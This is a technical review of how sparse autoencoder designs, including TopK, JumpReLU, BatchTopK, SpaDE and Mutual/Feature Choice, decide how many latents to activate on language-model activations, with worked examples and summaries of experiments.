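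Reconstruction error can't be used to detect this, because it keeps falling as k rises. Huang and colleagues trained SAEs with k set to 32, 64 and 128, and measured how often rarely active latents stayed active under paraphrase. The rate fell from 64.5% to 59.1% and then 49.7%, while reconstruction error at the largest dictionary size fell from 1.35 to 0.89. Changing the dictionary size changed the rate by less than two percentage points, so the number of active latents seems to be the cause of the drop.

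They attribute the decline to near-ties at the cutoff, where the last selected latent and the first rejected one have almost the same score. The share of tokens with a near-tie rose from 10% to 27% and 54%. We would expect this if the later places went to many weak latents of similar strength. But weak latents can carry information, and without an estimate of local dimension we can't say how many of the 128 places were surplus.

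A TopK SAE can have fewer than k active latents on a token. In the SAEs that Huang and colleagues trained, a ReLU follows the selection, so a latent can be among the k highest scores and still have a value of zero because its score is negative. They report that this often happens at the cutoff when k is large. On such tokens k is only an upper limit on the number of active latents, so setting it too high has less effect. The crowding figures also overstate the problem, since swapping two latents with negative scores doesn't change the code.

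### Codes that are not unique

Surplus latents cause a second problem when they point along directions that the other active latents already cover. Suppose that d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular unit vectors, and that the dictionary also contains the unit vector halfway between them. The point c + 2d₁ + 2d₂ then has many exact codes. Three of them, with the halfway latent in the middle, are:

- (2, 0, 2), with two active latents
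- (1, 1.41, 1), with three active latents
- (0, 2.83, 0), with one active latent

All three give zero error. An L1 penalty would favour the last, whose entries have the smallest sum, but a TopK SAE with k = 3 and no penalty has the same loss for all three. The same thing happens in any region where the directions of K active latents lie in a space of only L dimensions, with K greater than L. Some combination of those directions then adds up to zero, and adding a small multiple of its coefficients to the code changes the code but not the reconstruction.

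A dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, gives a condition under which a point's sparsest exact code is unique. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026), a textbook, proves that if a code reproduces a point exactly and its number of active latents is less than half the spark, every other exact code for that point has more active latents. In the example above, the spark is 3, so the guarantee covers codes with at most one active latent. A pair of exactly opposite directions lowers the spark to 2, and then the guarantee covers only the code with no active latents.

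*Position* (2025), which urges researchers to value agreement between training runs, applies a related condition to TopK SAEs. Under its theorem, two SAEs must learn the same dictionary, up to order and scale, if each code has at most k active latents, no two such codes give the same output, reconstruction is exact, and the data are varied enough. The proof uses a set of examples whose size is k times the square of the number of possible sets of k active latents, or 940,800 examples for 16 latents and k = 3. This data requirement is stricter than necessary, since a TopK SAE recovered the true directions almost perfectly from 50,000 points in a simulation with the same number of latents and the same k. Exact reconstruction is a bigger obstacle because trained SAEs usually leave a tenth or more of the variance unexplained.

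Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) study approximate reconstruction in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They prove that, for some dictionaries, every continuous encoder has an equally accurate alternative that uses the same dictionary but activates a different set of latents on some inputs. Two sparse autoencoders with the same dictionary and the same error can therefore differ in which latents are active, although the theorem does not show this for every dictionary.

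They also give a condition that rules out large disagreements. Write D for the matrix whose columns are the dictionary directions, and suppose that two codes z and z′ each reconstruct an activation to within a distance ε. Their outputs are then at most 2ε apart. If D never shrinks the squared length of a difference between two codes by more than a factor of 1 − δ, it follows that

‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2ε / √(1 − δ)

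When δ is small, the codes must be close. When the latents in the two supports are linearly dependent, δ is 1 and the bound does not limit how far apart the codes can be. The guarantee therefore fails when surplus latents are crowded into a region of few dimensions. It also fails when latents point in opposite directions. Nelson and colleagues address this second case by letting latents take negative values, so that one latent can represent both directions.

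A simpler condition, which Bhalla and colleagues use for their own recovery theorem, is based on the cosines between pairs of dictionary directions. If every cosine is smaller than 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value, an ideal search is guaranteed to find the correct support of k latents. But with 12,288 directions in 768 dimensions, at least one pair must have an absolute cosine of about 0.035 or more. This rules out the guarantee for k of 15 and above, including SAEs of this size with 32 or 64 active latents. Their codes may still be nearly unique in practice, because the condition is strict enough to cover the worst possible combination of latents, and real activations contain only some combinations.

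### Why the right count is not simply m

Curvature can make a region span more linear directions than its local dimension. A helix has local dimension 1 but spans three linear directions, and the torus in Bhalla and colleagues' experiments has local dimension 2 but spans four. The gap can also depend on the model. According to *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, the row number in a table takes up three or four linear directions in Gemma models, but only one in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B. The number of active latents a curved region needs also depends on whether the SAE covers it with one fixed group of latents or tiles it.

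The difference between the local dimension and the number of active latents needed is clearer when concepts have constant strength. Suppose there are 100 possible concepts, each adds its own direction at a strength of exactly 1, and three are present on every token. The activations are then 161,700 isolated points, one for each combination of concepts. The local dimension is zero at every point, so an SAE that matched its number of active latents to the local dimension would activate none. A dictionary with one latent per concept needs three active latents on each token. A dictionary of 161,700 latents could reproduce every point with just one active latent, but each latent would represent a combination of concepts instead of a single concept.

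Dependence between concepts has a similar effect. Most of the Llama 3.1 8B SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues studied have some latents that respond to the last digit of a year and others that carry information about the decade. Both kinds can be active on the same year, and both describe something real. But the year determines both the digit and the decade, so the activations form a single curve and the two concepts together add only one dimension.

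If the concepts are only partly dependent, the answer depends on how strongly they are correlated. Suppose that two concepts have perpendicular directions, a variance of 1 each and a correlation of 0.95. The local dimension is strictly 2, but 97.5% of the variance lies along one diagonal, and the other diagonal has a variance of only 0.05. If each active latent adds 0.1 to the loss, activating a latent for the second diagonal adds more to the loss than it removes on average. The loss is therefore lowest with one active latent, even though there are two concepts.

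An experiment by Bhalla and colleagues lets us compare the candidates directly. They made each artificial activation by adding together points from four manifolds, drawn at random from a set of 48. The set included eight types of manifold, such as circles, spheres and helices. Each activation therefore contains four concepts and, averaged over the types, has a local dimension of about 6.5 and spans about 10.5 linear directions. They trained TopK SAEs on these activations with values of k from 3 to 25.

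The best k depended on the test, and in neither test did it match the local dimension, 6.5. One test measured how well each manifold could be reproduced from only a few latents, about as many as the linear directions it spans. The score peaked near k = 4, the number of concepts. In the other test, groups of latents with linked activity matched the manifolds most clearly when k was between about 8 and 16, a range that includes the number of linear directions. The first result is harder to explain, because four active latents come to only one per manifold, too few for a fixed group to reproduce most of the shapes.

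## Fixed counts and fixed thresholds: TopK, ReLU and JumpReLU

A TopK SAE activates the same number of latents for every token. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activate each latent whose score exceeds a fixed cutoff, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens. Whether this number follows the local dimension m depends on how the variance is spread over the dimensions.

### TopK

Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, train a TopK network by repeating four steps:

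1. Compute a score for every latent from the activation.
2. Keep the k highest scores and set the rest to zero.
3. Multiply the remaining scores by their dictionary directions, and add them up to get the reconstruction.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the squared error, using only the k latents that survived step 2.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the method to large language models, and trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. Their encoder is

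z = TopK(E(x − c))

and the main loss is just the reconstruction error, because the selection step already makes the code sparse. One reason for their choice was control. With a sparsity penalty, researchers learn the average active count only after training, and may need several runs to get the one they want. With TopK they simply set k, which also makes SAEs of different sizes easier to compare. TopK had a lower error than ReLU SAEs at the same average active count, and its advantage grew with the size of the dictionary.

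Strictly speaking, k is an upper limit, because a ReLU sets any negative scores among the top k to zero. Gao and colleagues found that adding the ReLU made no visible difference to training, because the k highest scores are almost always positive when k is reasonably small. Even if a large k leaves some tokens with fewer than k active latents, this doesn't make TopK usefully adaptive, because the number of active latents depends on how many scores happen to be positive, not on how many latents are needed to represent the token.

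Gao and colleagues themselves call the fixed count "likely suboptimal" and say that ideally they would constrain the average instead, as BatchTopK later did.

### The L1 penalty

A ReLU SAE pays for the sum of its latents. To see how this affects a single latent, suppose that the dictionary directions are unit vectors at right angles to each other, and that the activation has a coefficient a along one of them. If the latent takes the value z, the remaining squared error along that direction is (a − z)² and the penalty is λ₁z, where λ₁ is the weight of the L1 penalty. The total is lowest at

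z = max(a − λ₁/2, 0)

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* and use it to study which parts of an activation survive the penalty. With λ₁ = 1, a coefficient of 0.4 leaves the latent inactive, and a coefficient of 3 gives it a value of 2.5. A ReLU encoder can apply this rule exactly by computing the coefficient and adding a bias of −λ₁/2.

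The same penalty therefore both sets the cutoff at λ₁/2, which lets the active count vary, and subtracts λ₁/2 from every latent that passes. This subtraction, known as shrinkage, adds (λ₁/2)² to the error for each active latent. Getting fewer active latents requires raising λ₁, which makes the remaining ones less accurate.

Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage by freezing the dictionary and the set of active latents, then adjusting the values of those latents to minimise the error. In ReLU SAEs the values tended to rise, as expected if the penalty had pushed them too low. In TopK SAEs the changes were smaller and had no consistent direction. The adjustment closed only part of the gap in error between the two designs, so ReLU SAEs must also have had a worse dictionary or worse choices of active latents.

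### JumpReLU

JumpReLU separates the cutoff from the value. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, motivate it with a latent whose score is high when its concept is present, and low but sometimes positive when the concept is absent. A ReLU lets the small positive scores through. Lowering the bias removes them, but subtracts the same amount from the correct activations. A JumpReLU latent has its own threshold θ, and outputs its score unchanged when the score is above θ and zero otherwise. The loss charges for the number of active latents instead of their sum:

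loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ L0(x)

θ is hard to learn because a loss that counts active latents gives no usable slope for θ on a single token. The average loss over many tokens does change smoothly with θ, because raising θ switches the latent off on the few tokens whose scores were just above it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the slope of this average from the tokens whose scores fall within a narrow window around θ.

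"Jumping Ahead: Improving Reconstruction Fidelity with JumpReLU Sparse Autoencoders" compares JumpReLU with TopK on Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries of about 131,000 latents at three layers. At the same average active count, JumpReLU SAEs preserved the model's predictions at least as well as TopK SAEs, and often slightly better. This is a fairer test of a varying count than comparing TopK with ReLU, because neither design has an L1 penalty that shrinks its latents. The evaluation also excluded special tokens, so the BOS token can't explain the difference. A varying count therefore seems to help on ordinary tokens, but the benefit in this model was small.

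The price λ does not directly determine the average active count. To reach averages near 16, 32 and 64 on GPT-2 Small, Bussmann and colleagues used prices of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008. On Gemma 2 2B they needed 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001, a twentyfold range instead of a fivefold one. They regard this tuning as a major drawback. Rajamanoharan and colleagues offer an alternative penalty that aims for a chosen count T:

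λ (L0(x)/T − 1)²

On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, this brought the average close to its target with about the same trade-off between error and sparsity. As written, though, the penalty applies to each token separately. Its average over tokens is λ times the sum of (average L0/T − 1)² and the variance of L0 divided by T², so it also discourages L0 from varying between tokens.

### A common price for each latent

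With orthogonal directions, one rule describes all the choices that minimise this kind of loss. Squared errors along perpendicular directions add up, so we can consider each latent separately. Leaving out a coefficient z adds z² to the error, while keeping it adds λ to the penalty. Keeping it is worthwhile when

z² > λ

The best active count is the number of coefficients larger than √λ.

JumpReLU training leads to the same threshold. According to Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the average slope of the loss with respect to θ is zero when the average of 2θ d·(x − x̂), taken over tokens whose score is exactly θ, equals λ. Here d is the latent's direction, and their convention counts a latent exactly at its threshold as half active. The error along d is then θ/2, so the expression equals θ² and, in this idealised case, every latent's threshold settles at √λ. If other active latents already cover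 part of d, activating this one removes less error, so its threshold has to be higher. This is a reason to learn a separate threshold for each latent.

TopK also keeps the largest coefficients, but its implied threshold differs between tokens. Suppose token A has coefficients of 3, 2, 1 and 0.5, and token B has 3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The table compares three rules that each use four active latents in total across both tokens.

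| Rule | Active on A | Active on B | Error on A | Error on B | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK with k = 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.13 | 1.38 |
| Price λ = 0.5 per active latent | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| L1 penalty with the same cutoff | 3 | 1 | 1.75 | 0.79 | 2.54 |

TopK uses its second latent on B to remove an error of 0.16, when a third latent on A would have removed an error of 1. A fixed penalty per active latent avoids this waste. The L1 penalty chooses the same latents as the fixed penalty, but shrinkage adds 0.5 to the error for each one, which outweighs the benefit. A similar effect may explain why TopK SAEs beat ReLU SAEs in practice despite using a fixed number of latents per token.

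Both tokens have four nonzero coefficients, and they get different numbers of latents only because the coefficients differ in size.

### When variance is spread thinly

A fixed threshold can give fewer latents to a region with more dimensions. Suppose several regions have the same total variance, each spreads its variance evenly over m perpendicular directions, and the coefficients are Gaussian. Each direction then has 1/m of the total variance, so coefficients get smaller as m grows and fewer of them pass the threshold. The table gives the average number of active latents for an ideal dictionary with one latent for each sign of each direction.

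| Price as a share of the region's variance | m = 6 | m = 14 | m = 30 | m = 62 | m = 126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.6 | 12.7 | 25.9 | 49.8 | 91.0 |
| 1% | 4.8 | 9.9 | 17.5 | 26.7 | 33.0 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 |

The number of active latents roughly follows the region's dimension when the sparsity penalty is lowest. At the highest penalty, the number peaks at 30 dimensions and then falls, and the region with 126 dimensions has the fewest active latents. The SAE then loses about 90% of that region's variance, compared with 4% for the region with six dimensions. If each direction had the same variance in every region, the number of active latents would be proportional to the dimension m at any penalty.

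Ma and colleagues prove related results for an activation that combines a single direction of constant strength with random variation spread evenly over n other directions. With an L1 penalty, the variance recovered from the random part falls exponentially as n grows, if the penalty and the random part's total variance stay fixed. TopK, which keeps K coefficients, recovers at most a fraction K(2 ln(2n) + 2)/n of the random part's variance, or about 17% for K = 10 and n = 1,000. Both methods usually keep the single direction if it is strong enough.

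They suggest that this may be why latents that seem to represent reasoning often respond to words such as "wait". The word adds one stable direction, while the reasoning may vary in many ways. In tests on several models, inserting a few associated words into text without reasoning activated between 45% and 90% of the candidate latents. This result fits the theory, but the tests didn't measure the dimension of either the word's contribution or the reasoning, so other explanations are possible.

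### Five clusters of known dimension

Hindupur and colleagues tested how trained SAEs respond to dimension, using artificial data whose dimensions they knew. They placed five Gaussian clusters, of dimension 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126, in a 128-dimensional space. Each cluster had equal variance in all of its directions, and all five had the same total variance. Each cluster's directions included all the directions of the smaller clusters.

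Each cluster had 6.4 million points, and the researchers used 70% of them for training. They trained ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, along with their own design, SpaDE, on the five clusters together. Each SAE had 512 latents. They tried k = 4, 8, 16 and so on up to 256 for TopK, and a range of penalties for the others. They measured the average number of active latents on each cluster, and the reconstruction error as a share of the cluster's variance.

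TopK used the same number of latents on every cluster, and its error grew with the cluster's dimension. The error on a cluster fell below 20% only when k was larger than that dimension. For example, k had to be at least 8 for the six-dimensional cluster.

The other three designs all used more latents on clusters with more dimensions. Their errors stayed below 20% on nearly all the clusters for most penalty settings. SpaDE's active count came closest to the dimension, and with one setting it almost equalled m on all five clusters. The ReLU and JumpReLU results match what the fixed-penalty calculation predicts for a low penalty. Higher penalties would eventually have limited the counts for the largest clusters, because these had the least variance in each direction.

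Hindupur and colleagues also looked at which latents were active together. When ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had many active latents, some latents were active on several clusters, which the researchers treat as a sign that the SAE has mixed up different concepts. That seems too harsh for nested clusters. The first six directions belong to all five clusters, so a latent that represents one of those directions should be active on every cluster.

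### SpaDE

SpaDE, short for Sparsemax Distance Encoder, scores latents by distance instead of direction. Each latent has a prototype wᵢ, a point in the same space as the activations, and its score is

yᵢ = −s‖x − wᵢ‖²

where s is a positive scale that the SAE learns. The closer the activation is to the prototype, the higher the score. SpaDE then replaces the list of scores with the nearest list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The set of all such lists is called the probability simplex, and the projection onto it is called sparsemax. In practice, it means subtracting the same number τ from every score and setting negative results to zero, with τ chosen to make the total 1.

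For example, if three latents have scores of −0.1, −0.3 and −1.5, subtracting τ = −0.7 gives 0.6, 0.4 and −0.8, so the code is (0.6, 0.4, 0) and two latents are active. If s were five times as large, the scores would be −0.5, −1.5 and −7.5, and the code would be (1, 0, 0). If s were a fifth as large, all three latents would be active, with values of about 0.44, 0.40 and 0.16. The number of active latents therefore depends on s as well as on how many prototypes lie near the activation.

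Because the values add up to 1, at least one latent is always active, and the reconstruction is a weighted average of the dictionary vectors. Averages of m + 1 vectors can cover a patch of a flat m-dimensional region, so a count of active latents close to m is plausible for this design, but the projection doesn't force the SAE to use so few. SpaDE's training loss also includes a penalty that multiplies each latent's value by the squared distance between its prototype and the activation, which encourages prototypes to move towards the data.

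Hindupur and colleagues also chose distances because a ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on everything to one side of a flat boundary, so it can't isolate a cluster that other clusters surround. They tested this in two dimensions with six clusters, alternately near to and far from the origin. They scored each latent with F1, which combines the share of its active points that belong to a cluster with the share of the cluster's points on which it is active. For a cluster near the origin that no straight line could separate from the rest, no ReLU or JumpReLU latent scored above 0.5, while the best SpaDE latents scored 1.

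SpaDE's count matched the dimension almost perfectly only after tuning. The scale s started at 1/256 and changed during training, and the researchers tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 10. They had to know the dimension to find the setting that matched it, and for real activations the dimension isn't known. The result therefore shows that SpaDE can follow local dimension, but not that it will in an ordinary training run.

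Hindupur and colleagues reused the best penalty from their artificial clusters on a small transformer. SpaDE still produced latents that matched parts of speech well, while the other designs needed new settings. This is some evidence that SpaDE's settings carry over, but it doesn't show that the number of active latents still matched the local dimension, because latents can match parts of speech without the active count being right.

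Later work with SpaDE shows how much the count depends on such choices. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, trained or reused eight types of SAE on OthelloGPT, a transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. With each type's default settings, average L0 ranged from 32.5 to 1,808, although the activations had only 512 dimensions. To compare the designs, they had to select versions with an average L0 near 219. They also tried a variant of SpaDE that scores latents by angle and has no scale s. Its average L0 stayed between 16 and 183 whatever the penalty.

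### Why TopK needed so many latents

TopK did much worse on the five clusters than it had to with a fixed count. An ideal rule that keeps each point's k largest coefficients, as in the earlier eight-direction example, loses only about 7% of the variance when k = m/2 and m is large. It would reach 20% error when k is about m/3.

The exact point where TopK crossed the 20% line can't be determined from this experiment. Hindupur and colleagues tested values of k that were powers of two, and every cluster's dimension was two less than a power of two. For the cluster with 126 dimensions, they tried 64 and 128 but nothing in between. Even so, the error at k = 64 was far above the ideal. The table compares that error with the errors from the ideal rule and from a rule that keeps the same k directions for every point.

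| Cluster dimension m | Largest k tried below m | Error, best k directions for each point | Error, same k directions throughout | Error, trained TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 4% | 33% | above 20% |
| 14 | 8 | 6% | 43% | above 20% |
| 30 | 16 | 7% | 47% | above 20% |
| 62 | 32 | 7% | 48% | above 20% |
| 126 | 64 | 7% | 49% | above 20% |

A shortage of latents doesn't explain the gap. The SAEs had 512 latents, and because the clusters were nested, 252 (two for each of 126 directions) could have represented the variation in all of them. The encoder was not too simple either, because one matrix multiplication gives every coefficient exactly when the dictionary directions are at right angles. The clusters' different centres would have added some error or used up a latent, but the effect was probably too small to explain the gap.

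This suggests that training failed to find a good dictionary. One possible reason is that each cluster was rotationally symmetric within its own subspace, so the data did little to push training toward perpendicular latents. When latents overlap, their scores mix several coefficients, and the k latents with the highest scores are no longer the best k to use. The training settings may also have contributed. TopK SAEs usually have an extra loss that revives latents that have stopped activating. Hindupur and colleagues gave this loss a weight of 1, whereas Bussmann and colleagues give the usual weight as 1/32.

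Two further tests could narrow this down. The first is Gao and colleagues' adjustment, which keeps the active latents and improves only their values. The second keeps the dictionary and searches for better latents. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) describes a way to do this that starts from the TopK code, computes the part of the activation that the code misses, uses that to correct the scores, and selects the top k again, repeating for up to 32 rounds. If the error remained high after both tests, the dictionary itself would be the problem.

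Until someone does this, the experiment is good evidence about TopK SAEs trained the way Hindupur and colleagues trained them, but not evidence that low error requires k to exceed the local dimension.

### From clusters to language models

The clusters differ from language model activations in ways that make dimension unusually important. Every direction within a cluster had the same variance, so the cluster's dimension was unambiguous and leaving out any one direction added the same error. In real activations, no clear line separates the directions that matter from those that don't. Each point also belonged to a single cluster, whereas a token can involve several concepts at once. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only mutually exclusive concepts.

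The largest cluster is also an unusual test of sparsity because it filled 126 of the 128 available dimensions. An SAE that matched its dimension would have had 126 active latents for a 128-entry activation, a far higher proportion than in the SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small.

The small transformer offers more realistic evidence. Hindupur and colleagues trained it on sentences from an artificial grammar resembling simple English, then trained SAEs on its 128-dimensional activations. The number of principal components needed to cover 99% of the variance differed between parts of speech, and so did the k at which TopK's error fell below 5%. So different tokens can need different counts in a network that learned its own representations. But the model had only two layers, and the number of principal components doesn't measure local dimension.

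The range of dimensions matters as well. The largest cluster had 21 times as many dimensions as the smallest, but in the last layer of RoBERTa, the estimates by Ruppik and colleagues varied by a factor of only about 1.5 across the middle half of tokens. A fixed count costs much less over such a narrow range. Suppose that half of all tokens vary in 40 directions and half in 60, with the same variance in every direction, and that an SAE has an average of 25 active latents. If it always chooses the best latents, then:

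- using 25 latents on every token loses 8.7% of the variance
- using 20 on tokens with 40 directions and 30 on those with 60 loses 7.6%
- applying one threshold to all coefficients loses 7.1%

Matching the count to the dimension removes about an eighth of the error. The threshold does slightly better because it also lets the count vary between tokens of the same dimension, depending on how many of their coefficients are large.

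## Sharing one budget across a batch: BatchTopK, Mutual Choice and Feature Choice

A single threshold for all tokens can reconstruct activations better than a fixed number of latents per token, but setting it through a penalty per active latent takes trial and error to reach the desired average number of latents. BatchTopK avoids that search by fixing the total number of active latents in a batch of tokens and keeping those with the highest scores. The number of latents a token gets therefore depends on how large its coefficients are compared with those of the other tokens, which is only loosely related to its local dimension.

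### The rule and its threshold

For a batch of n training tokens, BatchTopK computes the score of every latent on every token, keeps the n × k highest scores in the whole batch, and sets the rest to zero. Bussmann and colleagues used batches of 4,096 tokens, so with k = 32, BatchTopK keeps 131,072 scores, and any number of them can come from a single token. The loss is the same as for TopK.

Barez and colleagues write the same rule as an optimisation that chooses the nk pairs of a token and a latent with the largest total score. When the scores are positive, this choice also has the largest sum of squares. So if the dictionary directions are perpendicular unit vectors and the scores equal the true coefficients, no other choice of nk pairs gives a lower total squared error. The target k doesn't have to be a whole number. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained one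 small SAE with an average of 1.8 active latents per token, which in a batch of 500 tokens means 900 pairs.

The rule has an awkward consequence once training is over. A token's code depends on which other tokens happen to be in the batch, so the same sentence could get different codes on different occasions. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the batch rule with a threshold:

θ = the average, over many batches, of the smallest latent value that survived in the batch

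Any latent with a score below θ is then inactive. The result is a JumpReLU SAE, except that all latents share one threshold.

With large batches, this replacement changes little. Suppose the active count under a fixed threshold varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 15. The average over 4,096 independent tokens then has a standard deviation of 15/64, or about 0.23. A threshold that gives an average of 32 on the whole dataset will therefore give an average between 31.5 and 32.5 in nearly every batch. In effect, BatchTopK trains with a single threshold that adjusts as the SAE changes.

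### Two tokens and a budget of ten

Suppose that a batch has two tokens and k is 5, so the budget is ten, and that each latent's score equals the coefficient along its direction. Token A has two coefficients of 5, and token B has eight coefficients of 1. The batch rule keeps the ten highest scores, which are A's two and B's eight, so the reconstruction is exact. TopK would give each token five places, leaving three of A's unused and dropping three of B's coefficients, for an error of 3. If the coefficients vary independently, the local dimensions are 2 and 8, the same as the number of latents the batch rule gives each token.

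If we add eight noise coefficients of 0.6 to A and shrink B's coefficients to 0.5, the ten highest scores all belong to A, and B gets none of the budget.

| Allocation | Active on A | Active on B | Error on A | Error on B | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| TopK with k = 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.80 | 0.75 | 2.55 |
| Two for A, eight for B | 2 | 8 | 2.88 | 0 | 2.88 |

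BatchTopK still has the lowest total error, which it reaches by giving eight places to noise and none to B. B varies in eight directions in both versions of the example, but its active count fell from eight to zero because its coefficients were just below those of the noise on another token.

This trade may be acceptable to someone who wants to put reconstructions back into the model with as little damage as possible, but it gives no information to someone who wants to know which concepts are present on B.

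### One price per token or one per batch

In an appendix to *Priors in Time*, Lubana and colleagues explain the difference between TopK and BatchTopK more generally by treating each as a constrained optimisation. TopK requires the active count to equal K on every token, so each token needs its own Lagrange multiplier. BatchTopK only requires the average count across the batch to equal K, so it needs only one multiplier.

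A multiplier here acts as a penalty on each active latent, like the λ of a JumpReLU SAE. In the second version of the example, BatchTopK applies the same penalty to both tokens. It lies between 0.25 and 0.36, which puts the threshold between 0.5 and 0.6. TopK in effect applies a different penalty to each token, which adds the extra 0.55 of error in the table.

Lubana and colleagues also interpret the constraints as statistical assumptions about the codes. They take TopK to mean that every token has the same active count, and BatchTopK to mean that the counts are independent draws from one distribution with mean K. Their formula for BatchTopK penalises the absolute difference between a token's count and K, which would discourage low counts as well as high ones. The absolute value seems to be a slip, because the constraint they start from doesn't contain one. Without the absolute value, the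 penalty is proportional to the count, as in their formula for JumpReLU.

JumpReLU and BatchTopK are therefore closely related. JumpReLU fixes the penalty per active latent, which determines the average number of active latents, while BatchTopK fixes that average directly and so implies a penalty. They still differ in that JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. In BatchTopK, the encoder bias can shift a latent's score relative to the common threshold, but this also shifts the latent's value whenever it is active.

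*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) applies the same idea to layers instead of tokens, dividing a fixed budget for each token among the layers. It concerns transcoders, relatives of SAEs that reproduce what part of a model computes. Because a token's code doesn't depend on other tokens, the method needs no substitute threshold, but every token again has the same total budget.

### Results against TopK and JumpReLU

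Bussmann and colleagues trained all three designs on a billion tokens of web text, using layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They tried four dictionary sizes from 3,072 to 24,576 for GPT-2 and a single size of 16,384 for Gemma. They measured the reconstruction error as a share of the variance, and how much worse the model predicted the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activation.

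| Comparison | Reconstruction error | Damage to predictions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, against TopK | BatchTopK better in nearly all settings | BatchTopK better in nearly all settings |
| GPT-2 Small, against JumpReLU | BatchTopK better at k = 16, 32 and 64 | BatchTopK better at k = 16, 32 and 64 |
| Gemma 2 2B, against TopK | BatchTopK better | BatchTopK better |
| Gemma 2 2B, against JumpReLU | BatchTopK better at k = 16, 32 and 64 | BatchTopK better at k = 16, JumpReLU better at 32 and 64 |

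The comparison with TopK is the cleaner of the two, because the designs share a training loss and differ only in how they select latents. BatchTopK gains very little from the latents that the BOS token frees for other tokens. If every 128-token sequence begins with BOS, and BOS uses one latent instead of 32, the 31 freed latents give the other 127 tokens about a quarter of a latent each. Most of the benefit must therefore come from moving latents between ordinary tokens.

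The JumpReLU results are harder to interpret. Bussmann and colleagues chose penalties that brought JumpReLU's average number of active latents close to each target, but not exactly to it, and they used no extra loss to revive its inactive latents. On Gemma, the two measures also disagree at k = 32 and 64. They can disagree because squared error weights all directions equally, while the model's predictions may depend heavily on a direction with little variance. Separate thresholds could help JumpReLU keep such directions, but the experiment doesn't test this.

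Artificial data allows a closer match. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 known directions, with an average of 34 present at a time. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents at average active-latent counts from 15 to 45, five times at each count, and adjusted the JumpReLU penalty automatically during training to hit the target. They describe BatchTopK and JumpReLU as nearly equivalent, both in this benchmark and in earlier work on language models. We would expect this if the two methods differ mainly in which quantity they hold fixed. BatchTopK's clearest advantage over JumpReLU is then the convenience of setting the average count directly instead of adjusting a penalty to reach it.

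### Allocation as a matching problem

In *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, Ayonrinde (2024) arrived at nearly the same method independently. The paper starts from a table with one row for each of B tokens and one column for each of F latents, where each cell holds a score. An SAE may keep at most M cells, and the task is to choose the M that allow the best reconstruction. Different designs then correspond to different limits on the choice:

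- TopK keeps at most k cells in each row.
- Feature Choice keeps a set number of cells in each column.
- Mutual Choice keeps the M highest scores, wherever they are.

Mutual Choice is essentially BatchTopK. The names Mutual Choice and Feature Choice follow those for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few specialised subnetworks, called experts. In those models too, one can limit either the number of experts per token or the number of tokens per expert.

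Feature Choice also lets the count vary between tokens, but it controls how often each latent is active. Suppose one latent scores 4, 3 and 1 on three tokens, and another scores 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. With quotas of two and one, the first latent is active on the first two tokens and the second latent on the first token only. If the latents' directions are perpendicular, keeping the score of 0.5 instead of the score of 1 adds 0.75 to the squared error. But the second latent stays in use and keeps receiving training signal.

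Equal quotas would be a poor fit, because some concepts are far more common than others. In an existing SAE, Ayonrinde found that the frequency of the latents roughly followed a Zipf distribution, like the frequency of words in English. Feature Choice therefore gives the latent of frequency rank i a quota

mᵢ ∝ 1/(i + β)^α

with α of about 1 and β of about 6.8 for GPT-2 Small. To get actual quotas, the algorithm scales these numbers so that they add up to B × k, rounds them down, and caps the largest. With 6,144 latents, a batch of 1,536 tokens and an average of 49 active latents, the most common latent would be active on 1,432 tokens, the hundredth on 104 and the rarest on one. Equal quotas would give each latent about 12 tokens.

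Ayonrinde tested the methods on layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries 4 to 32 times the size of the activation. At the same sparsity, both methods preserved the model's predictions better than TopK. Zipf quotas beat equal ones by more than 10 percentage points of loss recovered, a measure of how much of the model's predictive ability survives when reconstructions replace activations. This is strong evidence against equal quotas, but it isn't evidence that Zipf quotas are the best alternative.

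The gains over TopK may not come from allocation alone. The Mutual Choice SAEs also had a new auxiliary loss that trains "dying" latents to reconstruct whatever the SAE has missed. A latent counts as dying if it is in the least frequently active quarter and is active less than 60% as often as the Zipf curve predicts. The Feature Choice SAEs were fine-tuned from the Mutual Choice ones, so they differed in training history as well as quotas.

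In the comparison with about 6,000 latents, neither Feature Choice nor TopK had any dead latents. At 16 million latents, the paper reports none for Feature Choice and cites a figure of 7% for TopK from earlier work. A quota of at least one token per batch rules out dead latents by definition, provided the batch has enough places. With 16 million latents and 32 active per token, giving every latent one place takes a batch of at least 500,000 tokens. More importantly, a latent that must be active somewhere in each batch will be active even when its concept is absent from the batch, so having few dead latents doesn't show that all the latents are useful.

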